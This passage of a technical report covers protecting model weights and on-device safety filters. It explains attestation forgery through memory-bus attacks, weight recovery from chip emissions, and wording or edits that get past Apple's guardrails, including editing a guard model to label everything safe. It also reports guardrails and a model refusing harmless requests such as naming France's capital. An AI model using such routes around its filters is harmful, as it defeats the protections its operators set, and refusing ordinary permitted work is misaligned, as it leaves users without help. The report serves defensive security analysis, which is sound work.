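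When Liu and colleagues ran ArrowRevelio with that second model, it matched 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.8% on a task with two possible answers. An operator who trains a model from scratch and never releases it would therefore be safe from this attack in its published form. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the older shuffling and scaling schemes may be enough in that case.

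That may be too optimistic, because an attacker can do part of the work without the public model. ArrowRevelio estimates the mask's direction from the disguised weights alone, and Collapse lines up the different versions and removes the masks before it uses the public model. The operator's remaining secrets would be the order and scale of the columns, which is all that TransLinkGuard and similar schemes relied on. An attacker might be able to find these another way, for example by adjusting them until the copy gave the same answers as the original. The test with the wrong GPT-2 model shows only that matching fails without the right reference.

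The assumption also limits what a thief can gain. If the base model is free, the thief gains only the operator's fine-tuning, which can be worth a lot when it comes from private medical or financial data, and very little when a competitor could produce something similar in a week. Operators with a valuable base model of their own have the most to lose, but these attacks threaten them least, provided that no version of the base model leaks. Copies of Gemini Nano have been on Hugging Face since 2024. If Google fine-tuned that version for a new product and disguised the result with ArrowCloak, an attacker would already have the reference model.

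## Confidential GPUs and edge boards: attestation and physical attacks

ArrowCloak and similar schemes disguise weights because most GPUs have no protected area. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs do, starting with the H100. In confidential mode, they work as an extension of the processor's TEE, so the operator can give them the undisguised weights. Companies can then install a proprietary model on a customer's server. According to NVIDIA, their biggest risk there is that the server's owner steals the weights. Confidential mode protects against an owner who attacks with software alone, but in 2025 researchers showed that someone who opens a server can forge its attestation reports with less than $1,000 of equipment.

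### From encrypted file to running model

On such a server, the model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and hides from the server's main operating system. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, everything that handles readable weights must be inside this boundary, including the key-value cache and the program that runs the model.

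NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure. The operator builds and signs the virtual machine's software, encrypts the model, and puts the decryption key on a key server with a list of conditions for releasing it. The customer then starts the virtual machine. In a measured boot, the server hashes each program before running it and combines the hash with a running value:

*new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next program)*

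If the customer alters any of the programs, the final value changes, and nothing that runs later can change it back.

Next, a verification service sends the virtual machine a random number, which must appear in the reply so that nobody can reuse an old report. The reply contains signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, and the software measurements. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. The service compares the evidence with the expected values, and the key server releases the decryption key only if everything matches.

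The virtual machine can now decrypt the model, but the weights still have to travel to the GPU through parts of the server that the customer controls. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how systems with chips like the H100 protect the weights in transit. The processor's TEE and the GPU set up an encrypted channel. The TEE re-encrypts the weights before sending them, and the GPU decrypts them into its own memory. The GPU also turns off debugging features that could copy the weights out.

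Running a model on a confidential GPU slows it much less than disguising the weights does. NVIDIA reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed, and attestation usually happens only once, at start-up.

Outsiders have had trouble checking NVIDIA's design because there are no full public specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs it from scattered documents and experiments. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the system encrypts the contents of certain messages between the driver and the GPU but leaves the details of the message queue readable. The paper describes the bulk data, which would include the weights, as secure.

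### Gemini on a customer's server

Google sells a product built this way. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, April 2025) announced that customers would be able to run Gemini models in their own buildings. Until then, organisations that had to keep their data on site could use only open models.

The version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud for sites with an internet connection runs Gemini 2.5 Flash on a Dell server with two Intel Xeon processors, 2 TB of memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, the only configuration Google Cloud accepts. The customer buys and maintains the server, and Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. A Google technician installs it on site. In its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, Google promises to protect both the weights and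 the customer's prompts while the model is in use, with confidential virtual machines and remote attestation based on Intel's SGX.

The server has to stay in contact with Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, so a customer can't disconnect the server and keep using the model indefinitely. Google also offers Gemini on air-gapped systems, which the US government has authorised for secret and top-secret work. These systems have no outside connection, so Google can't continuously check them over the internet.

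In 2026, Google Cloud began previewing newer Gemini Flash models on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that confidential computing on these GPUs hides prompts and fine-tuning data even from the people who run the machines. This claim is about customer data, but the same hardware can also protect model weights.

NVIDIA's design for supplying models this way doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels, bugs in the software that runs the model, or a dishonest administrator of the key server, according to the company's *Trust & Threat Model*. The exclusion of physical attacks matters most on a customer's premises, where the customer employs the guards and routine maintenance involves opening the server.

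### Reading secrets from the memory bus

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, separate from the processor. The processor encrypts confidential data before sending it there, so someone who taps the connection records only encrypted data. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption on current servers is deterministic. If *K* is the secret key, the encrypted value depends only on the data and the address:

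*C = E_K(address, data)*

When a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. An attacker can't decrypt it but can recognise it, and in some programs the pattern of repeats reveals a secret.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory bus, the connection between a processor and its memory. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

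| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | TEEs affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Ability to redirect, replay or corrupt encrypted memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on an AMD server |

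Battering RAM interferes with memory as well as observing it. Its interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says they extracted sensitive information from servers this way. WireTap only records traffic. It took less than 45 minutes to obtain a signing key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

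TEE.fail matters most for AI servers because it works on the newer DDR5 memory and on TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for recording memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their device could record only one of the server's many memory channels, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the processor to use main memory instead of its internal cache, and controlled the TEE's progress closely enough to time their recordings.

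Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted a small Intel program that holds the processor's certification key. To sign something, the program picks a secret number, *k*, and multiplies a point on a curve by it. For each group of bits in *k*, it looks up one entry in a table of multiples prepared in advance. With groups of four bits, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit number would need 64 lookups. The researchers recorded the encrypted table entries, then matched each lookup to an entry, which gave them *k* piece by piece.

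Anyone who knows *k* for a single signature can calculate the signing key. In ECDSA, the signature method involved, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and the signing key *d* satisfies:

*d = (s·k − z) / r* (mod *n*)

Here *z* comes from the hash of the signed message, and *n* is a fixed public number. The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side, so one recorded signing operation is enough.

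Intel and AMD say their TEEs aren't designed to stop these attacks, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix for TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Its older SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack because it encrypted the same data differently on every write, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up that protection to support 1 TB on servers. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic.

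### Why one stolen key can release the weights

A key server checks a report about the customer's machine rather than inspecting the machine directly. It accepts the report because a chain of signatures leads back to Intel. Intel certifies the processor's certification key, that key certifies a second key, and the second key signs the reports. With the certification key, Chuang and colleagues could certify a second key of their own and use it to sign any report.

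An attacker in that position can write a report that lists the hashes of the approved software and includes the key server's random number. Because every signature is valid, the key server sends the decryption key to an ordinary program on the attacker's computer instead of a protected virtual machine. That program can decrypt the weights and save them to disk. It can also run the model without the safety filters, even though the report includes their hashes.

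The GPU's separate signing key doesn't prevent this. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Intel explains that the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the connection to it, so a false processor report undermines both. In one test, the researchers ran a language model's front end without any TEE protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

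They didn't steal a large model's weights, but a large model would be no harder to attack this way than a small one, because the attacker steals a short key and the operator's own system then unlocks everything.

The Xeon Platinum 8592+ in Google's server belongs to the generation of Intel chips that Chuang and colleagues attacked, and Google's attestation relies on SGX. But they didn't test Google's product, and Google may check more than Intel's signatures. It asks customers for each server's service tag and other identifying information, which it could use to refuse keys to machines it doesn't recognize.

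Chuang and colleagues suggest two defences, lists of approved machines and checks on a machine's location. Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, points out that an attestation report looks the same whether a server is in a large data centre or a garage. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence from a second security chip, certified by the cloud provider, to show that the virtual machine is running on that provider's hardware.

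Both defences can stop a stranger from joining with a tampered machine, but they do little against a customer who is supposed to have the machine, since an approved server in the right building can still contain an interposer. The operator then depends on ordinary deterrents. A bank under contract with Google, for example, would risk a lawsuit by tampering with the server, probably for little gain, but a bribed technician or a foreign intelligence service would have less to lose.

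Some attestation keys are vulnerable even if nobody opens the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. AMD had designed the keys so that breaking old firmware wouldn't help an attacker to impersonate new firmware. The chip starts from a root secret, *S₂₅₅*, and repeatedly hashes it:

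*Sᵥ₋₁ = Hash(Sᵥ)*

Firmware version 20 receives a key derived from *S₂₀*. An attacker who breaks that version can calculate the values for earlier versions, but can't reverse the hash to find *S₂₁*. An attacker who has the root secret can calculate the values for every version.

Shen and Qin first ran their own code on AMD's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without publishing details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the chip's secret fuses but not from writing to them. One of their two methods permanently writes the attacker's public key into the chip, which then accepts the attacker's firmware as a newer version. The other works out the root secret bit by bit. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. Shen and Qin demonstrated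 the whole chain only on Milan and published their code.

### Measuring edge boards from outside

A camera or robot with a small AI board usually has no confidential GPU, and its owner can measure the electromagnetic signals the chip emits while running the model. BarraCUDA, an attack presented at USENIX Security 2025, used these signals to recover weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards.

The attacker tests guesses about a weight against the measured signal. Suppose the attacker feeds in a 3 and the chip multiplies it by the unknown weight. The result is 15 (1111 in binary) if the weight is 5, and 12 (1100) if it is 4. The signal tends to depend on how many bits are 1 or how many change, so the two weights should produce slightly different signals. One measurement is too noisy to tell them apart, so the attacker records many runs with different inputs, predicts the signal for every possible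 weight, and picks the weight whose predictions correlate best with the recordings.

TPUXtract, an attack on Google's Edge TPU, recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. It identifies each layer's type, size and other settings by comparing the layer's signal with signals from candidate layers that the attacker runs on the same type of chip. Its reported accuracy is 99.91%. An attacker who has only the architecture still has to train the network, but knowing the structure makes it easier to build a surrogate model, a copy that behaves nearly like the original.

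Both attacks targeted image-recognition networks, which are far smaller than language models. Recovering billions of weights by correlation would take much more analysis, and an error in an early layer could make the guesses for later layers wrong. Language model architectures are also less secret, since many companies start from a public one. For models that large, stealing the decryption key looks much more practical than measuring the weights.

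### Arm's realms on small devices

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would bring something like confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, to phones and other small devices. Unlike TrustZone's secure world, a realm can use as much memory as the device has available, and app developers can create one without a deal with the manufacturer. CCA also includes attestation, which TrustZone lacks.

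*GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to deliver a model to a realm. The device downloads a realm image, a package of software that a trusted third party has checked. The hypervisor sets aside memory for the realm, and a small trusted program copies the image into it and measures the contents. Once the realm starts, the hypervisor can no longer read or add to its contents. The realm then connects to the model's supplier, proves what software it is running, and receives the model. Apps on the device can query the model, and the supplier can send updates.

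In the test, a small image-recognition model needed 1.7 times as many processor instructions in a realm as in an ordinary virtual machine. No CCA chips were available, so the researchers used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions but doesn't show how long a real phone would take. The prototype ran only on the processor. Siby and colleagues point to Acai, another research system, as a way to connect realms to accelerators, which a language model would need.

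They assume that the attacker controls the device's software, and they leave out side channels. CCA encrypts protected memory, but TEE.fail broke servers that also encrypt theirs. A phone's memory is usually soldered in place, so an attacker can't just insert an interposer into a slot. That makes the attack harder and more likely to destroy the phone, but an attacker can buy several phones of the same model and needs to succeed only once.

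### Keeping the hardware: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple keeps its larger model off users' devices. A phone or Mac runs a small model and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process requests without keeping them. The device checks the server through attestation before sending a request, which is the reverse of how attestation works in Google's product. Apple also publishes compiled images of the servers' software so that researchers can inspect it.

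In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested what a device owner could do. Apple offers no general chat interface to the model, only features such as summarising an email. By turning off a built-in protection on a Mac, the researchers could send any request. They used this access to build a chatbot and run standard tests on the model. They also found that one type of token for authorising requests, meant for a single use, worked two to five times, and that the servers didn't check the signature on another type.

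None of this gave them the weights. Even with full control of the Mac, they could only send prompts to the server and read the answers. A filter in Apple's apps would no longer have applied to them, but they couldn't have removed one that ran on the server.

The drawback is that data leaves the device and the feature stops working without a connection. Dittmar and colleagues found that summarising a text uses the servers, that the device doesn't tell the user this, and that there is no setting to use only local models. Users also have to trust Apple to some extent, because researchers can't rebuild the published software from source code to confirm that the two match. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and others.

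Google Cloud's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* describes a collaboration with Apple that uses Google's confidential computing and technology from Intel and NVIDIA. Some of Apple's processing may therefore run in Google's data centres, where Apple would depend on Google's physical security. That is still much better than depending on the physical security of every customer.

### Which attackers each arrangement can stop

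RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should withstand. SL1 means withstanding amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 means withstanding ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels describe a whole organisation's security, so they fit a single product only roughly.

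Encrypting a model in a phone app stops few attackers beyond SL1, since Sun and colleagues copied such models with a public tool. Phone memory protected by TrustZone or a CCA realm should stop many attackers who have only software, but its designers don't claim that it stops an owner who attacks the hardware in a laboratory.

A confidential GPU server is harder to rate because its protection depends on whether the attacker has physical access. It might contribute to SL3 or higher against network attackers and administrators who never touch the hardware. An attacker who can open the case needs only a hobbyist's budget and tools to carry out the TEE.fail attack, although developing it took experts.

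For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, to generate and store the weights' encryption key itself, and to run only audited and signed code. An operator can already audit and sign its code, but a server in a customer's building can't meet the physical security requirement with the TEE alone.

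An operator that keeps physical control of the servers can add the missing physical protection itself, as in the purpose-built sites that RAND describes. A contract and a confidential server may be enough for a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose theft would mainly cost Google money. If a stolen model could help the thief carry out a serious attack, the operator would be wiser to keep the hardware in a building it controls.

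## Apple's on-device model: safety filters the device owner can inspect

Apple's small language model for phones, tablets and Macs has about 3 billion weights. The model and its safety filters run on hardware that belongs to Apple's customers, and in 2025 a researcher published decrypted rules from the filtering system. Since iOS 26, other companies' apps have also been able to use the model, through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework.

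### The protections Apple describes

According to Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple tries to keep profanity and unsafe material out of the training data. It then trains the model for safety in several languages and includes safety examples when training the adapters that specialise the model for particular features. Its list of sensitive content has 6 categories and 58 subcategories, in areas such as hate speech, controversial topics and stereotypes.

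While the model is in use, separate guard models, which Apple calls "guardrail models", label text as safe or unsafe. Apple trained them with extra data for individual languages and had people test its features for risks specific to each region. In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee says that a device's language and region settings influence the guardrails. The guardrails may therefore allow a request on one phone and block it on another.

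According to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the guardrails check the model's inputs, which are the developer's instructions, the prompt, and tool calls, in which the model uses one of the app's own functions. The guardrails also check the model's output, so they can block a harmful answer even if someone worded the prompt to get past the input check. When they block something, the app receives an error.

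9to5Mac reports that one outside group thinks requests most likely pass through an input filter, the model, and then an output filter, and fail if either filter finds unsafe content. Azish warns other developers in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* that harmless prompts can trigger the guardrail error when the model's files or the language settings aren't right. If so, the phone blocks requests when part of the system is missing, which is safer than running the model unfiltered. Apple's technical report doesn't give the guard models' size or error rates, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well those models work.

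The models Apple introduced in 2026 include a successor to the 3-billion-weight model and, for the most capable devices, a 20-billion-weight model that uses only 1 to 4 billion weights at a time. Apple says it uses language-specific guard models with this generation too.

### What app developers can change

Apple (2025) describes the guardrails as a base level of safety and tells developers to add their own protections. Apple trained the model to obey a developer's instructions over a user's prompt, so the instructions are a good place for safety guidance. A diary app, for example, can tell the model to respond to gloomy entries with empathy. Developers should never put a user's text in the instructions, because the model would give it the same authority as the developer's. Apple's engineers admit that careful instructions are "not bulletproof". A developer who wants more control can offer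 a fixed set of prompts to choose from, block certain keywords, or train a classifier for the app's own risks.

Apple compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes line up. The comparison holds only if the layers have different weaknesses. Two models in Apple's filter for text messages in Indian English, which isn't part of the Foundation Models framework, share a weakness. The first detects promotional messages and the second sorts transactional messages into subcategories, but both process the same text in the same way. When Agyemang and colleagues added invisible characters to their test messages, the second model changed its answer on five of the seven that hadn't fooled the first. The language model's guardrails may be more independent of each other, since one checks the request and another checks the answer.

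Developers can also loosen the guardrails with a setting for apps that transform existing text. The Apple employee on the forum suggests using it to turn the guardrails off when summarising news articles, but warns that the model may still refuse. The developer who started the thread *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* says the setting has no effect when an app requests a fixed data structure rather than ordinary text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, another developer whose app was blocked over a harmless name from sport asks Apple for a way around this limit.

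No setting turns off the refusals that Apple trained into the model. In a forum thread titled *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app reports that the app summarised users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data without trouble on iOS 26, but that the model refused every request on the second test version of iOS 27. The error showed that the refusals came from the model itself, and the looser guardrail setting did not prevent them.

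Developers can retrain the model to a limited extent by adding a LoRA adapter. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer doesn't intend it to, so an app with its own adapter may depend more on the guard models.

Many developers wanted looser guardrails because the early ones blocked so much harmless text. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers describe failures on mainstream political news and on any article about a death. One developer building a camping assistant had more than half of the prompts blocked, including questions about purifying water. Another found that a test version wouldn't name the capital of France but would answer the same question about the fictional lands of Gondor and Westeros. The next test version answered both. MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* reports frequent refusals when a prompt contained the names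 of Apple products. These are individual complaints, several about unfinished software, so they don't give an overall error rate.

### The published rules

The rules that the researcher published in 2025 include fixed lists of words and phrases. One reader, trebligdivad, found a file that combined many entries for avoiding the subject of death with others that corrected the capitalisation of Apple's brand names, so some rules only tidy the text rather than restrict its subject.

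Apple's technical report describes a similar "overrides list", to which Apple may add terms related to a newly discovered risk while it works on a better fix for the next model. A slur in a prompt might then trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating a Genmoji, a custom emoji. The published rules fit this description, but it's an inference that they are the same list.

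People could already read parts of Apple's safety system in August 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted Apple's instructions for an image safety filter. They told a model to reply "Safe" or "Unsafe" and, if the input was unsafe, to name which of 12 categories it violated. Someone who reads those instructions learns the categories but still has to guess how the model will label a particular input.

Anyone with a fixed list of filter rules can work out how the filter will treat a text, because a program compares the text with each entry and takes a set action if it finds a match. They can do this on their own computer, without making failed attempts that someone might notice. Readers quickly saw that Apple's rules didn't seem to include "unalive", a common online substitute for words about killing and suicide. Apple could add it, but people would invent another substitute. Broader rules would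 catch more substitutes but also more innocent text. For example, a rule against "dead" might block a question about a dead battery.

Publishing a blocklist does less damage if the list targets exact words. Someone who wants a Genmoji of a particular slur gains little from learning that the slur is on the list, because a different word won't do, but someone who wants to discuss a forbidden subject can describe it in other words. Lists are therefore better suited to blocking slurs and brand names than whole topics, whether or not they are public.

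Most people who type a euphemism into their own phone aren't a danger to anyone. The greater risk comes from strangers who write text for someone else's model to process, such as an email that the recipient's phone will summarise. They can use a published list to word the message, but it must still get past the guard models and the model's own training. Those layers have also failed. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports that researchers at RSAC, the security conference organiser, got past the protections in 76 of 100 trials, and that Apple later strengthened them.

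Publication also helps people who want to improve the filter. A commenter in the forum discussion *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters* suggests that people could use the release to find harmless material that the filter wrongly blocks, and that bad actors could use it to disguise harmful material. The first use could help a developer whose app keeps receiving an unexplained error.

### Editing a model on the device

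A device owner might also change a filter instead of finding words that pass it. In November 2026, Agyemang and colleagues reported editing some of the small models in Apple's operating system on a jailbroken virtual iPhone. They overwrote four weights (16 bytes) in a model that chooses between grouping a user's events and showing the most recent. The edit switched the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and left it evenly split on the eighth. In another model, which predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, they reversed the signs of a few weights in the last layer, and every test answer changed from "not engaged" to "engaged".

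Both are prediction models, not safety filters. The researchers also loaded the edited models themselves, so they didn't show that the phone's own software would act on the altered predictions. But in the code they inspected, they found no checksum or signature check on the weights when the phone loaded or ran them.

Apple protects these files with the sealed system volume, a read-only section of storage that holds the operating system. When the device starts up, it verifies a signature that covers the whole volume. According to Agyemang and colleagues, an attacker who gains full control of the running software on an ordinary iPhone can read the models in this volume but can't edit them. The researchers could edit them because the jailbreak let them suspend the seal. When they restarted the device, the seal returned and the model gave its original answers. An attacker who also controlled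 the start-up process could make the changes survive a restart.

A guard model is also a set of weights, and its last layer turns activations into a label. If Apple stores one the same way, the owner of a jailbroken device could probably edit it to label everything safe, and the phone would use the altered version. A list of rules would be even easier to change, because the owner could delete an entry without working out which weights matter. The study doesn't show that either edit would work on Apple's real filters. The first model is tiny, and a larger one might need a more careful edit.

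The seal may not cover the language model or its filters. According to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation for developers, the model may be unavailable because it is still downloading. Agyemang and colleagues say models that download on demand are stored outside the sealed volume, where an attacker wouldn't have to break the seal to change them. Such files would need a separate check, and the researchers didn't test edits to them.

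The researchers recommend that the phone hash each model file when loading it and compare the result with the expected value. This check would have detected every edit they made to the weights. It wouldn't suit models that the phone is meant to retrain on the user's own data, since their weights change legitimately. Apple marks three of the models in the study as retrainable, and the researchers suggest signatures for those. An owner who controls the operating system could also remove the check, so it would help more against an intruder with limited access.

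The researchers didn't report the missing check to Apple, because exploiting it requires full control of the device. They did report a crash and two leaks of internal information. Apple declined all three reports, saying they didn't cross a security boundary.

### How a corrected filter reaches devices

Correcting a filter takes longer on people's devices than on Apple's own servers, where the new version can check every request from then on. Apple changes the on-device model in routine operating system updates, and its documentation lists three versions so far: one for releases 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. A phone that stays on 26.3 keeps the first version.

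Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists the model for 26.4 and guardrails that block harmless content less often among the changes for February 2026. Apple released 26.4 to the public on 24 March, according to applech2 (2026), a Japanese news site. That release also contained the protections against RSAC's attack. Apple had known about the attack since October 2025, so users waited about five months for the fix. Developing and testing it probably took much of that time. A server filter would have needed the same work, but Apple could then have switched all its servers to the new filter without waiting for anyone to install an update.

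Apple does have faster ways to send updates to devices. Agyemang and colleagues describe two that don't require a new operating system: downloads on demand, and a system for delivering different versions of a model for comparison. Apple may use one of these for its filters. The developer who started the thread *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* found that requests from an unchanged app began to fail around the release of 26.5, although Apple lists no new model for that release. A separate guardrail update would explain this, but nobody in the thread confirmed one.

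Fixed lists have an advantage here because Apple can add a word to a small file without retraining anything. App developers can update their own lists quickly too. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* notes that a prompt written into an app's code can't change until the next release. If the developer keeps the prompt on a server, the app can fetch the latest version at launch and save a copy for offline use. The developer can also try a change on a small group of users and undo it if it causes problems. Apple's advice is about prompts, but the same method would work for a list of blocked keywords. A phone that stays offline would keep using the old list.

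App developers can't undo a change to Apple's model in this way. When an update makes the model refuse harmless requests, as the health app's developer found on iOS 27, developers can reword their prompts or switch to another model, but they can't restore the old version on their users' phones. Adapters don't solve the problem either, because each works with only one version of Apple's model and developers have to train a new one after every change.

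## Guard models small enough for a phone

Apple hasn't published the size of its guard models, but any guard that runs on a phone has to fit in the memory the main model leaves free. In July 2026, the start-up PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a language model with 27 billion weights that runs on an iPhone. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use about 6 GB for its model. Bonsai's weights take up 3.9 GB, which leaves about 2.1 GB for the key-value cache, the activations and a guard.

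### What a second model costs

Bonsai fits on a phone only because PrismML rounded its weights heavily. It was made from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and 18 GB in a good 4-bit version. In the phone version of Bonsai, each weight is either −1 or +1, and each group of weights shares one 16-bit number that sets their scale, for an average of 1.125 bits per weight.

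The cache grows as a conversation gets longer, so a guard that fits at the start might not fit later. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the page for a larger version of the model, describes two ways to slow this growth. The software stores each number in the cache in 4 bits, and about three quarters of the model's attention is linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token.

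The delay depends on what the guard reads. PrismML's *1-bit Bonsai 27B* reports a speed of 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, so a 200-token answer takes about 18 seconds. If a guard has to approve the finished answer, the user waits those 18 seconds plus the guard's running time before seeing anything. A guard that reads only the prompt finishes before the model starts. Running a guard also uses power and heats the phone. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that Bonsai produced about 672 tokens per percentage point of battery charge, and that the chip slowed slightly after a little over five minutes.

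Researchers at the chip company Qualcomm measured how much arithmetic a guard adds. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, counted the operations needed to generate one token, with and without a guard of about 1 billion weights:

| Main model | Alone (billions of operations) | With guard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 2.15 | 4.60 | 114% |
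| Qwen2, 1.5B | 2.84 | 5.28 | 86% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4.55 | 7.00 | 54% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.24 | 8.68 | 39% |

The guard adds about 2.45 billion operations whatever the main model's size, so it doubles the work only if the main model is equally small. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 54 billion for Bonsai, so the same guard would add less than 5%. Memory is a tighter limit than computation for a main model that large.

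### Shrinking a guard to 440 MB

In 2024, Meta released a guard model for phones, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024). Meta started with a language model that would take up 2.8 GB on a phone, which is more than Bonsai leaves free. Removing the four of its 16 layers that changed their input least, and narrowing the rest, reduced it to 2.1 GB. Rounding the layers' weights to four bits brought it down to 0.9 GB, and rounding the table that turns tokens into numbers brought it to 0.5 GB.

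The last saving, 131 MB, came from removing the connections to output tokens that a guard doesn't need. The original model could output about 128,000 different tokens, but a guard needs only 20, for "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of the hazard categories and some punctuation.

To round a group of weights, Fedorov and colleagues first calculated a step size, *s*, from the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. They then replaced each weight *w* with the nearest available multiple of *s*:

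*s = max|w| / 7.5*

*rounded w = s × round(w / s)*

The multiples run from −8 to 7, which gives the 16 values that four bits can represent. If the largest weight is 0.75, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.04 becomes 0. The researchers applied this rounding during training so the guard could adjust to the errors. They also trained it to imitate a guard with 8 billion weights, which raised its score by 1.3 points.

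The English training data consisted of labelled answers that Llama models had given to prompts from a public collection of conversations. Meta added human-written and synthetic conversations in other languages. The test set was Meta's own, based on a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. The researchers reported the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless examples the guard flags, and the F1 score. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged examples that really are unsafe, with recall (*R*), the share of unsafe examples that the guard flags:

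*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

In English, the compressed guard had an F1 of 0.904 and a false-positive rate of 8.4%. The uncompressed guard of the same family had 0.899 and 9.0%, and the 8-billion-weight guard had 0.939 and 4.0%. If people's requests resembled the test set, someone who made 50 harmless requests to the compressed guard would have about four of them blocked.

Compression did more damage in some other languages, raising the false-positive rate from 6.0 to 13.5% in German and from 1.2 to 7.2% in French. In Fedorov and colleagues' results, the small guard matched or beat the uncompressed one's F1 in four of eight languages other than English, though they say five. Its false-positive rate wasn't lower in any of the eight.

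The guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token on a Motorola Razr phone, using only the CPU. At 440 MB, it would fit beside Bonsai with about 1.7 GB to spare. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt their wording to get past it, and they warn that such attacks may work. Since Meta published the weights, an attacker can practise on a private copy.

### How rounding can weaken refusals

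A main model is also trained to refuse some prompts, and rounding its weights can weaken those refusals. The error in each weight is small, but errors can build up because every layer adds up thousands of products and passes the totals to the next. If the model would only narrowly refuse a dangerous prompt, these errors may make it answer instead. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that the errors tend to cancel out on ordinary prompts, but that an attacker can word a prompt so that its effect adds to them.

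Removing weights, or pruning, carries a similar risk because developers usually remove the weights that matter least to a model's general language ability. Huang and colleagues point out that refusals make up a tiny part of that ability, so the weights behind them can look unimportant. The pruned model may write as fluently as before but refuse less often. Rounding also helps an attacker who can change bits in memory, for example with Rowhammer. One flipped bit barely changes most 32-bit weights, but it can turn a 4-bit weight of 3 into −5.

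Nakka, Dani and colleagues built a guard because of this problem (*LiteLMGuard*, 2025). They ran rounded versions of small models on phones and asked them dangerous questions directly, without any jailbreak. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe answers more than 80% of the time. They didn't test unrounded versions, so the results don't show how much of the problem came from rounding. Some of these models may have refused few dangerous questions even before rounding.

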